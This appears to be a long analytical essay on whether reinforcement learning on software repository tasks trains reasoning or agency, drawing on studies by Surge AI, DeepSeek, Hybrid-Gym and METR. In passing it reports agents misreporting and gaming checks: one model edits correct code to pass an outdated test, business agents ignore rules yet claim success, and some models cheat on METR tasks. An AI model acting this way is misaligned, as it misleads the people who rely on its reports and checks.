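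The training run was small, so it probably taught the model little new knowledge about software. It went through the tasks about once, in 108 steps with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 13,824 attempts. Meta's SWE-RL experiment used about 60 times as many, though each was a single response rather than a long session. Training changed only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. There was no supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no example solutions to copy.

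The reward is the same partial credit used for the ferry bug, except that it drops to zero if an attempt breaks anything that worked before. Suppose an attempt passes all 12 requested checks but breaks one of 100 existing tests. If the reward were the share of all 112 tests passed, the attempt would get 0.99, and the model would lose almost nothing by breaking an old feature to finish a new one. Under Surge AI's rule, the attempt gets 0, so no amount of new work makes up for a regression. Terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so they use partial credit alone.

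The rule rewards careful work only through its results. An attempt gets the same score whether the model caught the regression by running the old tests or avoided it by reading the code closely. The reward could therefore improve either checking or thinking, and finding out which requires examining the trained model.

### Gains on six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt.

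| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes across several files | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
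| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over many hours | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The pooled result is more convincing than most of the individual ones. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one, and the intervals for SWE-Marathon, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE all include zero. When Mehta and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one, the average gain was 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

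Surge AI ran the trained model only once on each benchmark, and agents' scores vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, in which the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A typical standard deviation was 1.5 points per run, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The gain of 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro is a little over twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The original Kimi model's score on DeepSWE also varied, from 31.0% on the public leaderboard to 26.5% in Surge AI's own run with the same harness.

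Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used harnesses that the model had not encountered in this training, with different tools and prompts. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in particular suggests that the model learned more than the conventions of its training harness.

The trained model also took fewer steps, even though it did more checking. The median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Better working habits may explain the drop, but clearer thinking before acting would also reduce the number of steps.

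### How the original model failed

In Surge AI's own DeepSWE run, the original model failed 83 of 113 tasks. The median failure still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 59% of the failures passed at least 80% of those tests. In 84% of the failures, the model broke nothing that had worked before. A model that lacked basic knowledge of the software would not have come so close so often.

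When an attempt nearly passes, the missing part may still have been the hardest. Most tests for a feature can cover routine behaviour that any competent attempt gets right, while a few cover a case that needs insight. In the ferry example, the short repair passes all four export tests and fails only on the invoices, which are the difficult part. A near miss could therefore come from careless work or from a gap in understanding.

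Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training, mainly on tasks that only the trained model solved, and found four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost requirement | Wrote two methods of a web-framework component as free-standing functions | Put both methods on the component and passed all 137 tests |
| Narrow testing | Made default values work only in unnamed functions, and tested only those | Started with the named function in the specification, then tried other forms |
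| Silent regression | Stopped web pages from shifting as they loaded, partly by deleting two components that had to stay | Noted what had to stay before editing, and kept both components |
| Weak ground truth | Treated a two-dimensional equation as one-dimensional, and tested the program on data built the same way | Built an independent two-dimensional test |

In the equation task, the model had to write a program that solves a differential equation in two dimensions, without access to the reference functions. The original model treated one dimension as enough, wrote a one-dimensional program, and then produced test data under the same assumption. The test passed, but it could not have exposed the mistake because the test data shared it.

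The trained model used the method of manufactured solutions, in which one chooses the answer first and works out the question that leads to it. A textbook equation shows how this works. Suppose a program must find the function u(x, y) that satisfies

−(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f(x, y)

for a given f, with u equal to zero at the edges of a square whose sides run from 0 to π. Choose u = sin x · sin 2y as the answer. Differentiating twice in x gives −sin x · sin 2y, and differentiating twice in y gives −4 sin x · sin 2y, so f must be 5 sin x · sin 2y. A correct program that receives this f will return sin x · sin 2y. A program that ignores the y direction will return an answer five times too large. In the benchmark task, a test of this kind exposed an instability before the model submitted its work.

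Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught "a way of finishing work" and that the original model already had most of the domain knowledge. The training set contained no equation solvers, so the model had presumably learned the technique earlier. But choosing a function and deriving its input is mathematical reasoning. Deciding to look for an independent check seems more like agency, although a model answering a maths problem in one response makes a similar decision when it substitutes its result back into the original equation.

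The choice of tasks also favors the agency view. When only the trained model solves a task, it will nearly always have done something right that the original model got wrong. Mehta and colleagues did not count the four kinds of failure across all tasks before and after training, so the examples illustrate possible improvements without establishing how common each kind was.

The claim that the model already had the knowledge doesn't distinguish agency training from reasoning training either. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who argue that much of the gain from RL on reasoning problems comes from making a model more likely to produce solutions it could already sometimes find. If so, reasoning training also relies on existing ability.

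### Training on office work

Ritchie and colleagues left software engineering out of the training tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a smaller open-weight model, on 363 office tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns with tools and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

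Ritchie and colleagues attribute the improvement to "goal-directed execution", the ability to stay on track during a long task with many parts. The agent sets a goal, acts, updates its information about the situation and compares the result with the goal. A large goal breaks down into smaller ones, and each needs the same cycle. In one successful office task with 42 tool calls, they identified 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep.

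Goal-directed execution consists of four behaviours. Ritchie and colleagues illustrate how each can go wrong when an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel:

- Goal formation means choosing the right immediate target. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easier to compare, but it can hide the fact that an annual contract renews next week.
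- State construction means gathering the relevant facts and keeping track of them. An agent might notice that a tool is used mostly by automated accounts, then count only human logins and conclude that nobody needs it.
- Goal stability means keeping to the larger requirements while fixing a local problem. Cancelling a cheap tool may close a budget gap but break another tool that depends on it.
- Verification means getting evidence that the work is complete. A list drawn from the finance workbook can be consistent and still leave out subscriptions that staff paid for on their own cards.

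Ritchie and colleagues found similar failures in office work and in code. In a scheduling task, the original model ruled out a first-year statistics course because every course had to be at second-year level. Later, while fixing an overloaded term, it added that course and reported that the schedule met the rule. In a repository task, it correctly wrote a parser that preserved certain control characters, then found an old test written for the previous behaviour and changed the correct code to pass it. The trained model kept to the requirement in both tasks.

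The researchers chose these examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, but they also measured behaviour across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to inspect files, per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Files changed that the reference solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
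| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Average position of the first test, as a share of the attempt | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Attempts in which more editing followed a passed test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

The share of attempts with a formal test nearly doubled, which is some of the best evidence for the agency view. Running a test is an action, and this count doesn't depend on a researcher's reading of selected attempts. The other measures are harder to interpret. A shorter patch that touches the right files may come from better habits or from a better understanding of the problem.

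The higher score is unlikely to be due to chance. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the percentages correspond to about 150 solved tasks before training and 192 after, a net gain of 42. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, these two numbers should have been about equal, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. Ritchie and colleagues did not study why the trained model failed tasks that the original had solved.

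### What the office experiment leaves open

It is less clear that RL caused the improvement. Before RL, Ritchie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, because the original model rarely completed the office tasks. The model may have learned its testing habits by imitating those attempts. In a companion paper on the same training run, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning and RL. The October study avoids this problem because it used RL alone.

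The companion paper also describes a minimum reward for effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria still received 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using a wide enough range of tools. An attempt that met none of the criteria could get 0.40. Training thus directly rewarded the model for acting and finishing, but not for running tests, so the rise in testing needs another explanation. The researchers did not run a comparison without the minimum reward.

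The office tasks also overlapped somewhat with programming, since they included work in a terminal. Ritchie and colleagues call the link between long, complex tasks and the improvement a hypothesis, and note that the model may instead have become more persistent or better at following instructions. They also did not train another model on the same amount of software work, so it is unclear whether office practice is a good substitute.

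Neither Surge AI study tested mathematics, science or any other pure reasoning skill, so neither can show that reasoning stayed the same. The companion paper gives scores for the parts of BFCL-V4, a test of how well models call software functions. The multi-turn and agentic scores each rose by about five points. On single-turn requests, the score rose by 2.6 points for examples from real users and fell slightly for examples written for the benchmark. One would expect this pattern from agency training, but function calling is a narrow test of reasoning, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

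Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the results. Its sales page *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers repository tasks, terminal tasks and environments for office tools, and advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks". The October paper reports its margins of error and the small number of tasks behind its largest gain, but a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would strengthen the case considerably.

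### Switching off long reasoning

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares thinking and acting more directly. The company tested the same model in two modes. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it acts or answers. In non-thinking mode, it skips this step but can still use tools and respond to their results.

| Benchmark | Non-thinking | Thinking |
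|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 77.2 | 80.3 |
| MCP-Mark (work in outside software) | 26.5 | 38.0 |

Without long reasoning, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by only one point. The model could apparently get most of what it needed by reading files, running code and responding to the results. This is good evidence that repository work depends heavily on the ability to act and adjust.

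Reasoning training may still have mattered. The model had already gone through RL on reasoning problems, which may have improved its performance in both modes, and a model can do some reasoning without writing it out. Long reasoning also helped much more on Terminal-Bench and MCP-Mark than on SWE-bench Verified, which may contain many bugs that a strong model can fix without much deliberation.

### Whether the habits carry over to other work

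If repository training teaches a general way of finishing work, it should also help with tasks outside software. The office experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, and the October study tested only coding and command-line work. Transfer between coding tasks is weaker evidence of a general skill, because they share many actions. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), for example, reports that agents explore repositories with very similar commands across different kinds of coding task.

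DeepSeek compared training on code and search with training on a wider range of agent tasks. It created 4,417 tasks in 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools. One task was to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a meal budget that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek applied RL to a fine-tuned version of V3.2 using only these artificial tasks, in non-thinking mode. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, which tests customer service under a company's rules, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test agents outside software. RL on only code and search environments did not improve results on any of the three benchmarks.

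This is the strongest evidence against the idea that repository training teaches a general ability to finish work. It is compatible with a narrower version of the agency view, in which a model learns to act well in the environments where it practises and needs varied practice to act well elsewhere. However, the comparison was not controlled, because the model trained on code and search was V3.2-Exp, an earlier experimental release. DeepSeek also shows the results only in a chart, without exact scores.

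Xiaomi's results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* attributes gains on other agentic tasks to large-scale code training. But it introduces this result as coming from training on all of Xiaomi's agent environments, which also included 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tool tasks. If the run included those tasks, the two companies' results are consistent. If it used code alone, the amount of training may explain the difference, since Xiaomi had about 120,000 code tasks and DeepSeek lists fewer than 25,000 for V3.2.

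DeepSeek also found that V3.2 often rechecked its work unnecessarily, which pushed some attempts past the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. This lowered its scores, particularly on MCP-Mark. An agent has to learn when to stop checking, and the right point may differ between a repository with a quick test suite and an office system with no tests.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran tested coding agents on business work at a fictional company. The company was set up in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. The agents used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and worked by writing and running code. In one task, an agent had to supply two customers with 40 and 30 office chairs by different deadlines, keep a profit margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on supplies.

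On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Performance broke down as the researchers added more decisions and constraints. One agent, told to buy only from American suppliers, looked for words such as "American" in company names when it could have checked their addresses. Another, told to dispose of water-damaged circuit boards, assumed they were in a fridge, found no fridge listed in the system and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. Agents also ignored explicit rules and almost always reported success.

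Ivanov and colleagues suggest that coding feedback causes this overconfidence. A programming mistake usually produces an error message, but Odoo accepts a valid order even if it breaks company policy. A model trained on code may therefore learn to treat a job as finished once the program runs. If they are right, repository training does teach agency, but some of the habits it teaches are wrong for other settings.

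The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it did not compare models before and after repository training. Some failures also came from weak reasoning, since the harder tasks were difficult even for people to work out without a computer. GPT-5 often planned as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or better but scored lower because it made more mistakes using Odoo's programming interface, so planning a solution and carrying it out were at least partly separate skills.

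Both models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The mistakes also resemble the lost requirements and weak checks that Mehta and colleagues found in the original Kimi model. After RL with hidden tests, these were less of a problem on the tasks they examined. This training might reduce such mistakes in business software too, but they did not test their model there.

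## The case that neither label fits

Neither "reasoning training" nor "agency training" may be a useful label for repository training, for two reasons. First, repository work may combine skills that are useful only together, so a label for one of them would describe the training badly. Second, the important distinction may be between work whose results are easy to check and work whose results are hard to judge. Maths problems and repository tasks would then belong together, even though a maths problem takes a single response and a repository task may take a hundred turns.

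### What coding agents spend their steps on

*Hybrid-Gym*, a February 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI, examines what kinds of action make up repository work. The researchers collected 200 successful trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of several kinds of task, and used o3-mini to sort every action into one of five groups. They checked 20 cases by hand and agreed with o3-mini each time. The table gives the results for three established benchmarks.

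| Kind of action | Fixing issues (SWE-bench) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench) | Building libraries (Commit-0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and reasoning | 6.0% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| Exploring the repository | 49.1% | 40.3% | 27.3% |
| Running existing code | 4.7% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Writing the solution | 12.7% | 16.2% | 53.8% |
| Verifying the solution | 27.6% | 25.9% | 10.9% |

Only the first two profiles are similar, although the researchers describe all three that way. An agent building a library spends over half its actions writing code and much less time exploring.

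Whether agents mostly reason or mostly act depends on whether one counts actions or tokens. Only 6% of the actions in issue fixing are labeled reasoning, but each action gets one label, so the thinking that leads an agent to search for a particular word is presumably labeled exploration. He and colleagues counted tokens and found that most of what their models wrote was thinking, though they studied puzzles and a simulated shop.

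The researchers had a practical use for these figures. Reasoning, exploring and writing together make up about 68% of the actions in the first two columns and 82% in the third, and an agent can practise all three on a plain copy of the files. Running and verifying code usually takes a working installation, which is the expensive part of preparing repository tasks. So they designed four training tasks that do without one:

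- In function localization, the agent reads a description of what a function does, without its name or location. It has to find the function among nearly 3,000 others, on average, and write its documentation.
- In issue localization, the agent reads a GitHub issue, finds the code responsible and leaves a comment there with a plan for the fix. It succeeds if the comment is in a file that the real fix changed.
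- In dependency search, the agent gets a function and has to find everything in the repository that the function calls directly, then add a comment above each item.
- In function generation, the agent rewrites a function after the researchers have deleted its contents. They test the result in a separate script that contains only the function and the code it depends on.

The first three tasks never require the agent to change what a program does, but they exercise skills that a repair needs. In the ferry company's program, a dependency search on the invoice code would lead to the date function, a connection that someone making the quick fix would overlook.

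The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, on 4,470 successful attempts at these tasks by stronger models. The table compares this fine-tuned model with the same base model trained on R2E-Gym, a set of 3,321 trajectories, all from issue-fixing tasks.

| Benchmark | Original model | After R2E-Gym | After Hybrid-Gym | Gain from Hybrid-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
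| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 25.4 |
| SWT-Bench Verified | 9.01 | 4.39 | 16.86 | 7.85 |
| Commit-0 Lite | 8.34 | 11.56 | 13.45 | 5.11 |

Training on issue fixing made the model much better at fixing issues but worse at writing tests. SWE-Gym, a smaller set of issue-fixing trajectories, had the same effect. A third set, SWE-smith, improved both skills. Its 5,016 trajectories, which Yang and colleagues also used for Kimi-Dev, raised the SWE-bench score for fixing issues to 40.2 and the SWT-Bench score for writing tests slightly, to 10.62. Training on fixes can therefore improve test writing, but not reliably, which would be odd if it trained a single general ability, whether reasoning or agency.

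A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model gives a cleaner comparison because the training sets were almost the same size. It solved 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 491 trajectories of issue fixing, and 12.8% after training on 500 trajectories of function localization. The difference is only 11 issues out of 500 and could be chance, but training on localization worked about as well even though it included no examples of bug fixing.

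### How the skills combine

The scores for the 32-billion-parameter model allow a rough calculation of how two of the skills work together. Before training, 45.6% of its patches changed the correct file. Afterwards, 75.4% did. If an agent must find the right file before it can fix anything, then

share of issues solved = share with the right file × share of those fixed

The product of the agent's file-finding and fixing rates rose from 0.456 × 0.154, or 7.0%, before training to 0.754 × 0.430, or 32.4%, after it. If training had improved only file-finding, the product would have been 0.754 × 0.154, or 11.6%, a gain of 4.6 points. If it had improved only fixing, the product would have been 0.456 × 0.430, or 19.6%, a gain of 12.6 points. Those two gains add up to 17.2 points. The actual gain was 25.4 points, and the other 8.2 came from both skills improving together.

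This calculation is approximate, since a patch in another file sometimes works and the newly located bugs may be harder than the rest. It also understates how many skills are involved, because "fixing" includes understanding the fault, using the editing tool correctly and not getting stuck. An agent that repeats itself indefinitely won't fix a bug even if it has diagnosed it correctly. The share of attempts in which the agent avoided repeating the same action three times in a row rose from 70.6% to 98.2%.

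The bundle argument needs evidence that practising some of the skills helps little without the others. Otherwise, a defender of the two labels could reply that two factors remain distinct even when multiplied, so one can label finding the file as agency and understanding the fault as reasoning, and report how much each improved. *Hybrid-Gym* looked for this evidence by removing components from its training tasks.

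### Three tasks that taught little

They tested the resulting models on 50 of the easier SWE-bench issues. Each issue is worth two percentage points, and the score of a model that solves 20 has a standard error of about seven points, so only large differences between scores mean much.

In the first altered task, the agent described its edit instead of making it. The researchers took the function-localization trajectories, deleted the steps in which the agent wrote into the file, and put the same text into its closing message. The searching and thinking were unchanged, but performance on SWE-bench collapsed.

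The second training task used problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, which require writing code but not exploring a repository. The researchers put each problem into a dummy repository so that the model used the same harness and tools. This training did not transfer effectively to SWE-bench, and it did worse than training on documentation writing, in which the agent describes a given function. That task is much easier than solving a competition problem, but the agent does it inside a real project.

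The third task was an edit that required almost no reasoning. The agent had to rename a function without updating the other places that used the name, which takes a single replace command. Transfer improved as the researchers moved from this task to documentation writing and then to function localization.

| Training task | Reasoning | Exploring | Editing files | Effect on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
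| Function localization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear improvement |
| The same, with the plan in a message | Yes | Yes | No | Performance collapsed |
| Competition problems in a dummy repository | Yes | No | Yes | Little transfer |
| Renaming a function at a given place | No | No | Yes | Little transfer |

Tasks with two of the three ingredients lost nearly all of their value, as we would expect if the skills multiply, since a product is close to zero whenever one factor is. If the skills added up instead, those tasks should have kept a good part of their value. The competition problems are especially hard to reconcile with a single label for the training, because they require hard reasoning and the dummy repository makes them agentic in form, yet they did little for real repository work.

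The third task is the weakest test. Renaming a function at a stated location removes both exploration and reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The researchers also compared training on equal numbers of trajectories from the shortest and longest quarters of their data. The long ones helped far more, but they contain more of everything, including reasoning and exploration.

The first result has a different problem, because a low score doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. The untrained model often failed at editing files. If it learned to search well but still couldn't edit, it would score close to zero on SWE-bench despite the improvement. The experiment shows that an agent needs these skills together to succeed, but not whether a model has to learn them together.

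Kimi-Dev suggests that a model doesn't have to learn the skills for software tasks together. Its earlier training included simulated agent sessions, but it still learned most of its skills separately and combined them afterwards.

### Imitation and reinforcement

*Hybrid-Gym* used only imitation learning, not RL, which may explain some of its results. A model trained by imitation learns the form of its examples as well as their content. If every example ends in a message rather than an edit, the model learns to finish by writing a message.

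Training on successful trajectories from o3-mini made the model worse at issue localization, while trajectories from Claude and a large Qwen model helped. The o3-mini trajectories often put a thought in one turn and the matching action in the next. After training on them, the model produced turns that contained only thoughts and never called a tool. When the researchers joined each thought to the action that followed it and changed nothing else, the same trajectories transferred well.

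RL would probably have corrected such a habit if the model still edited files in some attempts, because attempts that change no files fail the tests. The collapse after plan-only training may therefore result more from imitation than from repository work. However, the RL version of Kimi-Dev was also tied to the format of its workflow until it was trained on some agent data, so RL doesn't remove the problem when the training never rewards acting.

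The result most relevant to RL is that the model learned more from 500 trajectories spread across 500 repositories than from 500 trajectories drawn from seven large ones. Training on the 12 repositories used in SWE-bench gave no advantage. The model apparently learned a general way of working in unfamiliar code rather than knowledge of particular projects.

The skill that training improves most will depend on which skill the model is weakest in. Qwen2.5-Coder got stuck in loops and mishandled its editing tool, so it gained a lot from better tool use. Meta's Llama model in SWE-RL rarely produced a correctly formatted edit before training. The much stronger Kimi model that Surge AI trained could already search and edit, and training seemed to make it check more thoroughly. Verification makes up 27.6% of the actions in issue fixing but no more than 9% in any of Hybrid-Gym's four tasks, so those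 tasks would probably have helped the Kimi model little.

The same 1,000 repository tasks could mainly improve tool use in one model, diagnosis in another and checking in a third. A label such as "agency training" would then describe how a particular model responds to the tasks, so a developer could not determine it from the tasks before training. The label might also stop being accurate partway through a run, once the model had mastered the skill that was holding it back.

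### Cheap to check and hard to check

The other argument against the two labels is that, if RL improves whatever developers can score, the number of turns in a task may matter much less than whether the task has a good test. RL needs a score for every attempt, and a run may involve hundreds of thousands of attempts, so scoring has to take little time and compute. Competition maths and repository tasks both meet this condition.

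Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has put forward an influential version of this idea. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, "especially on easily verified programming tasks", as developers scaled up RL. Greenblatt found that progress on agentic software engineering had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt has since described AI agents as strongest on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and require few new ideas.

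The ferry bug meets all three conditions in that description, since it is a software task, a test suite can show whether the repair works, and any experienced programmer would know the method. Making the booking program pleasant to use is also a software task, but no test can show whether it has been done. A new scheduling algorithm might be easy to test but require an idea that nobody has had.

Checkability cuts across the difference between reasoning and agency, as four examples show.

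| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| One response is enough | A competition maths problem | Judging a philosophical argument |
| Many turns | A repository task | Designing a new test for AI models |

If the number of turns mattered most, models should do about equally well across each row. If checkability matters more, they should do well in the left column and worse in the right one, whether or not the task involves acting.

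METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has used tasks of all these kinds except competition maths. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another drew on conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR's broader November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to its full title, these are also getting harder to measure.

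Both of the hard-to-check examples in the table come from that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the models' abilities continued to grow exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

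A model can judge an argument in one response, while designing an evaluation takes longer and involves many decisions. Models fell short on both, so the shortfall isn't specific to reasoning or agency. This is the best evidence for putting checkability first.

The evidence still covers only two tasks, and they differ from repository repair in more than how easy they are to check. Designing a useful evaluation takes an original idea, which Greenblatt lists as a separate condition. Models have also probably had far more practice at fixing bugs than at grading philosophy. Finally, having METR's staff judge a design useful is a demanding standard, which many designs by capable people would presumably fail too.

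Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A yes-or-no question about usefulness can hide this kind of progress. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that ability at tasks such as proposing research ideas may therefore build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

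In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations, was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and said that much more research is needed. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The METR tasks were easier as well as more verifiable, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of verifiability.

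### Who does the checking

"Easy to check" can mean two things, with different consequences for training. It can mean that the developer can score a finished attempt, which RL requires, or that the model can check its own work while it can still change it.

A repository task usually provides both a score for the developer and feedback for the model. In the ferry example, the developer gets a score from the hidden export tests, and the model can discover from the visible invoice test that the quick fix breaks something. A competition maths problem also gives the developer a score, but the model can often check its work only by rereading it. Similarly, in Ivanov and colleagues' business tasks, the researchers could spot a breach of company policy, but the software didn't warn the agents about it.

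The first kind of checking affects what developers can train. The second affects how well an agent performs during a task, because an agent that can test its work can keep trying until something passes. This advantage is closely related to agency, since it requires a model that can act, see a result and try again. So a version of the checkability argument that relies on feedback during the task gives a reason why multi-turn work in a repository goes so well, but it doesn't replace the distinction between single-turn and multi-turn work.

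The DeepSeek results suggest that what a model practises matters, as well as whether the developer can score it. DeepSeek's code and search tasks were as checkable as its artificial agent tasks, but only training on the artificial ones helped with work outside software.

### A search for the dividing line

If checkability and novelty explain where agents are strong, their effects should be visible in detailed results. A June 2026 analysis of METR's own task data found almost no sign of these effects.

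The method was to find tasks on which AI models did better or worse than expected. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from how long a task takes a skilled person. The analysis subtracted the prediction from the actual success rate:

surprise = actual success rate − predicted success rate

If a model's curve predicts 60% success on a one-hour task and the model succeeds 85% of the time, the task scores +0.25, which means it is easier for the model than expected for its length. The author averaged these scores over two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6).

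GPT-5.4 then entered each task's environment, looked at the files and instructions, and rated the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether an agent could check its exact score as often as it liked using few resources, whether it got informative error messages, and whether it could recover from any mistake. Others were whether known approaches would be enough and whether the task resembled those that developers probably train on. Some factors combined several answers, and two of these combined factors followed Greenblatt's description, one with the software condition and one without.

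The author had named three factors in advance as the most promising. Their effects were small, one was in the wrong direction, and the margins of error were wide. Of the other factors, only the one for known approaches stood out, and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

The author still believes that AI abilities are uneven and thinks the data and the method were probably at fault. The strongest reason given is that METR's tasks are too alike. Nearly all are software tasks from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade every one. Because automatic grading is possible throughout, it can't explain differences between the tasks, and the analysis could only examine the checking that an agent does for itself during a task. The null result therefore doesn't count against METR's November comparison, which went beyond automatic grading.

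The ratings were also rough. Yes-or-no answers lose detail, and GPT-5.4 saw only what an agent would see, without a reference solution that might have shown how much original thought a task needed. Its ratings of which tasks resembled other companies' training data were guesses. The human completion times behind the predictions depend on who counts as an expert. Models that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved without cheating, which could have hidden a real pattern.

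Repository tasks are all easy to check, so that property doesn't predict which of them a model will find hard or learn most from. This makes the explanation less useful than it first appears, even though the objections are fair. The author's best guess relies instead on how close a task is to those that models trained on, and on whether an agent can reach a solution through a series of small, measurable improvements, although the second property may not matter when the work is routine. METR had speculated along similar lines about why agents did better on MirrorCode, a newer set of programming tasks, than on its main set. It suggested that either the precise specifications helped or AI companies had already trained on similar tasks.

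It is hard to tell whether models do well on a task because it resembles their training or because its results are easy to check, since developers choose training tasks that they can score. Models might be good at repository repair because tests provide reliable feedback, or because they have practised it heavily. Developers could find out by training a model just as heavily on work that is hard to judge and comparing the gains. They have also begun to score work without relying on tests. Nvidia used a second language model to score single-turn repairs, and the same approach can score an essay or a research plan, though less reliably.

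If the checkability argument is right, choosing between reasoning tasks and agentic ones determines less than it seems about which abilities will grow, because both kinds of training are likely to favor work with clear answers. But checkability can't replace the two labels. A maths problem and a repository task may be equally easy to score, but only the second gives a model practice at running commands, handling surprises and deciding when to stop.

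Even a repository task can't be classed cleanly as checkable or uncheckable. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged. At the ferry company, tests can check that the exports include the last day and that no customer pays twice, but not whether it was wise to make the same correction in two separate files, where the next programmer may update one and forget the other. RL with those tests would reward that repair as much as one that makes the correction in a single place, though a maintainer might accept only the second.

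## What software time horizons measure

AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. Depending on which of the three answers is right, the reason may be that models solve harder problems, stay on task for longer, or have improved mainly where a program can check the result. Most of the evidence for the trend comes from time horizons that METR calculates on software tasks, so METR's method limits what the trend can show about reasoning and agency.

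### How METR computes a horizon

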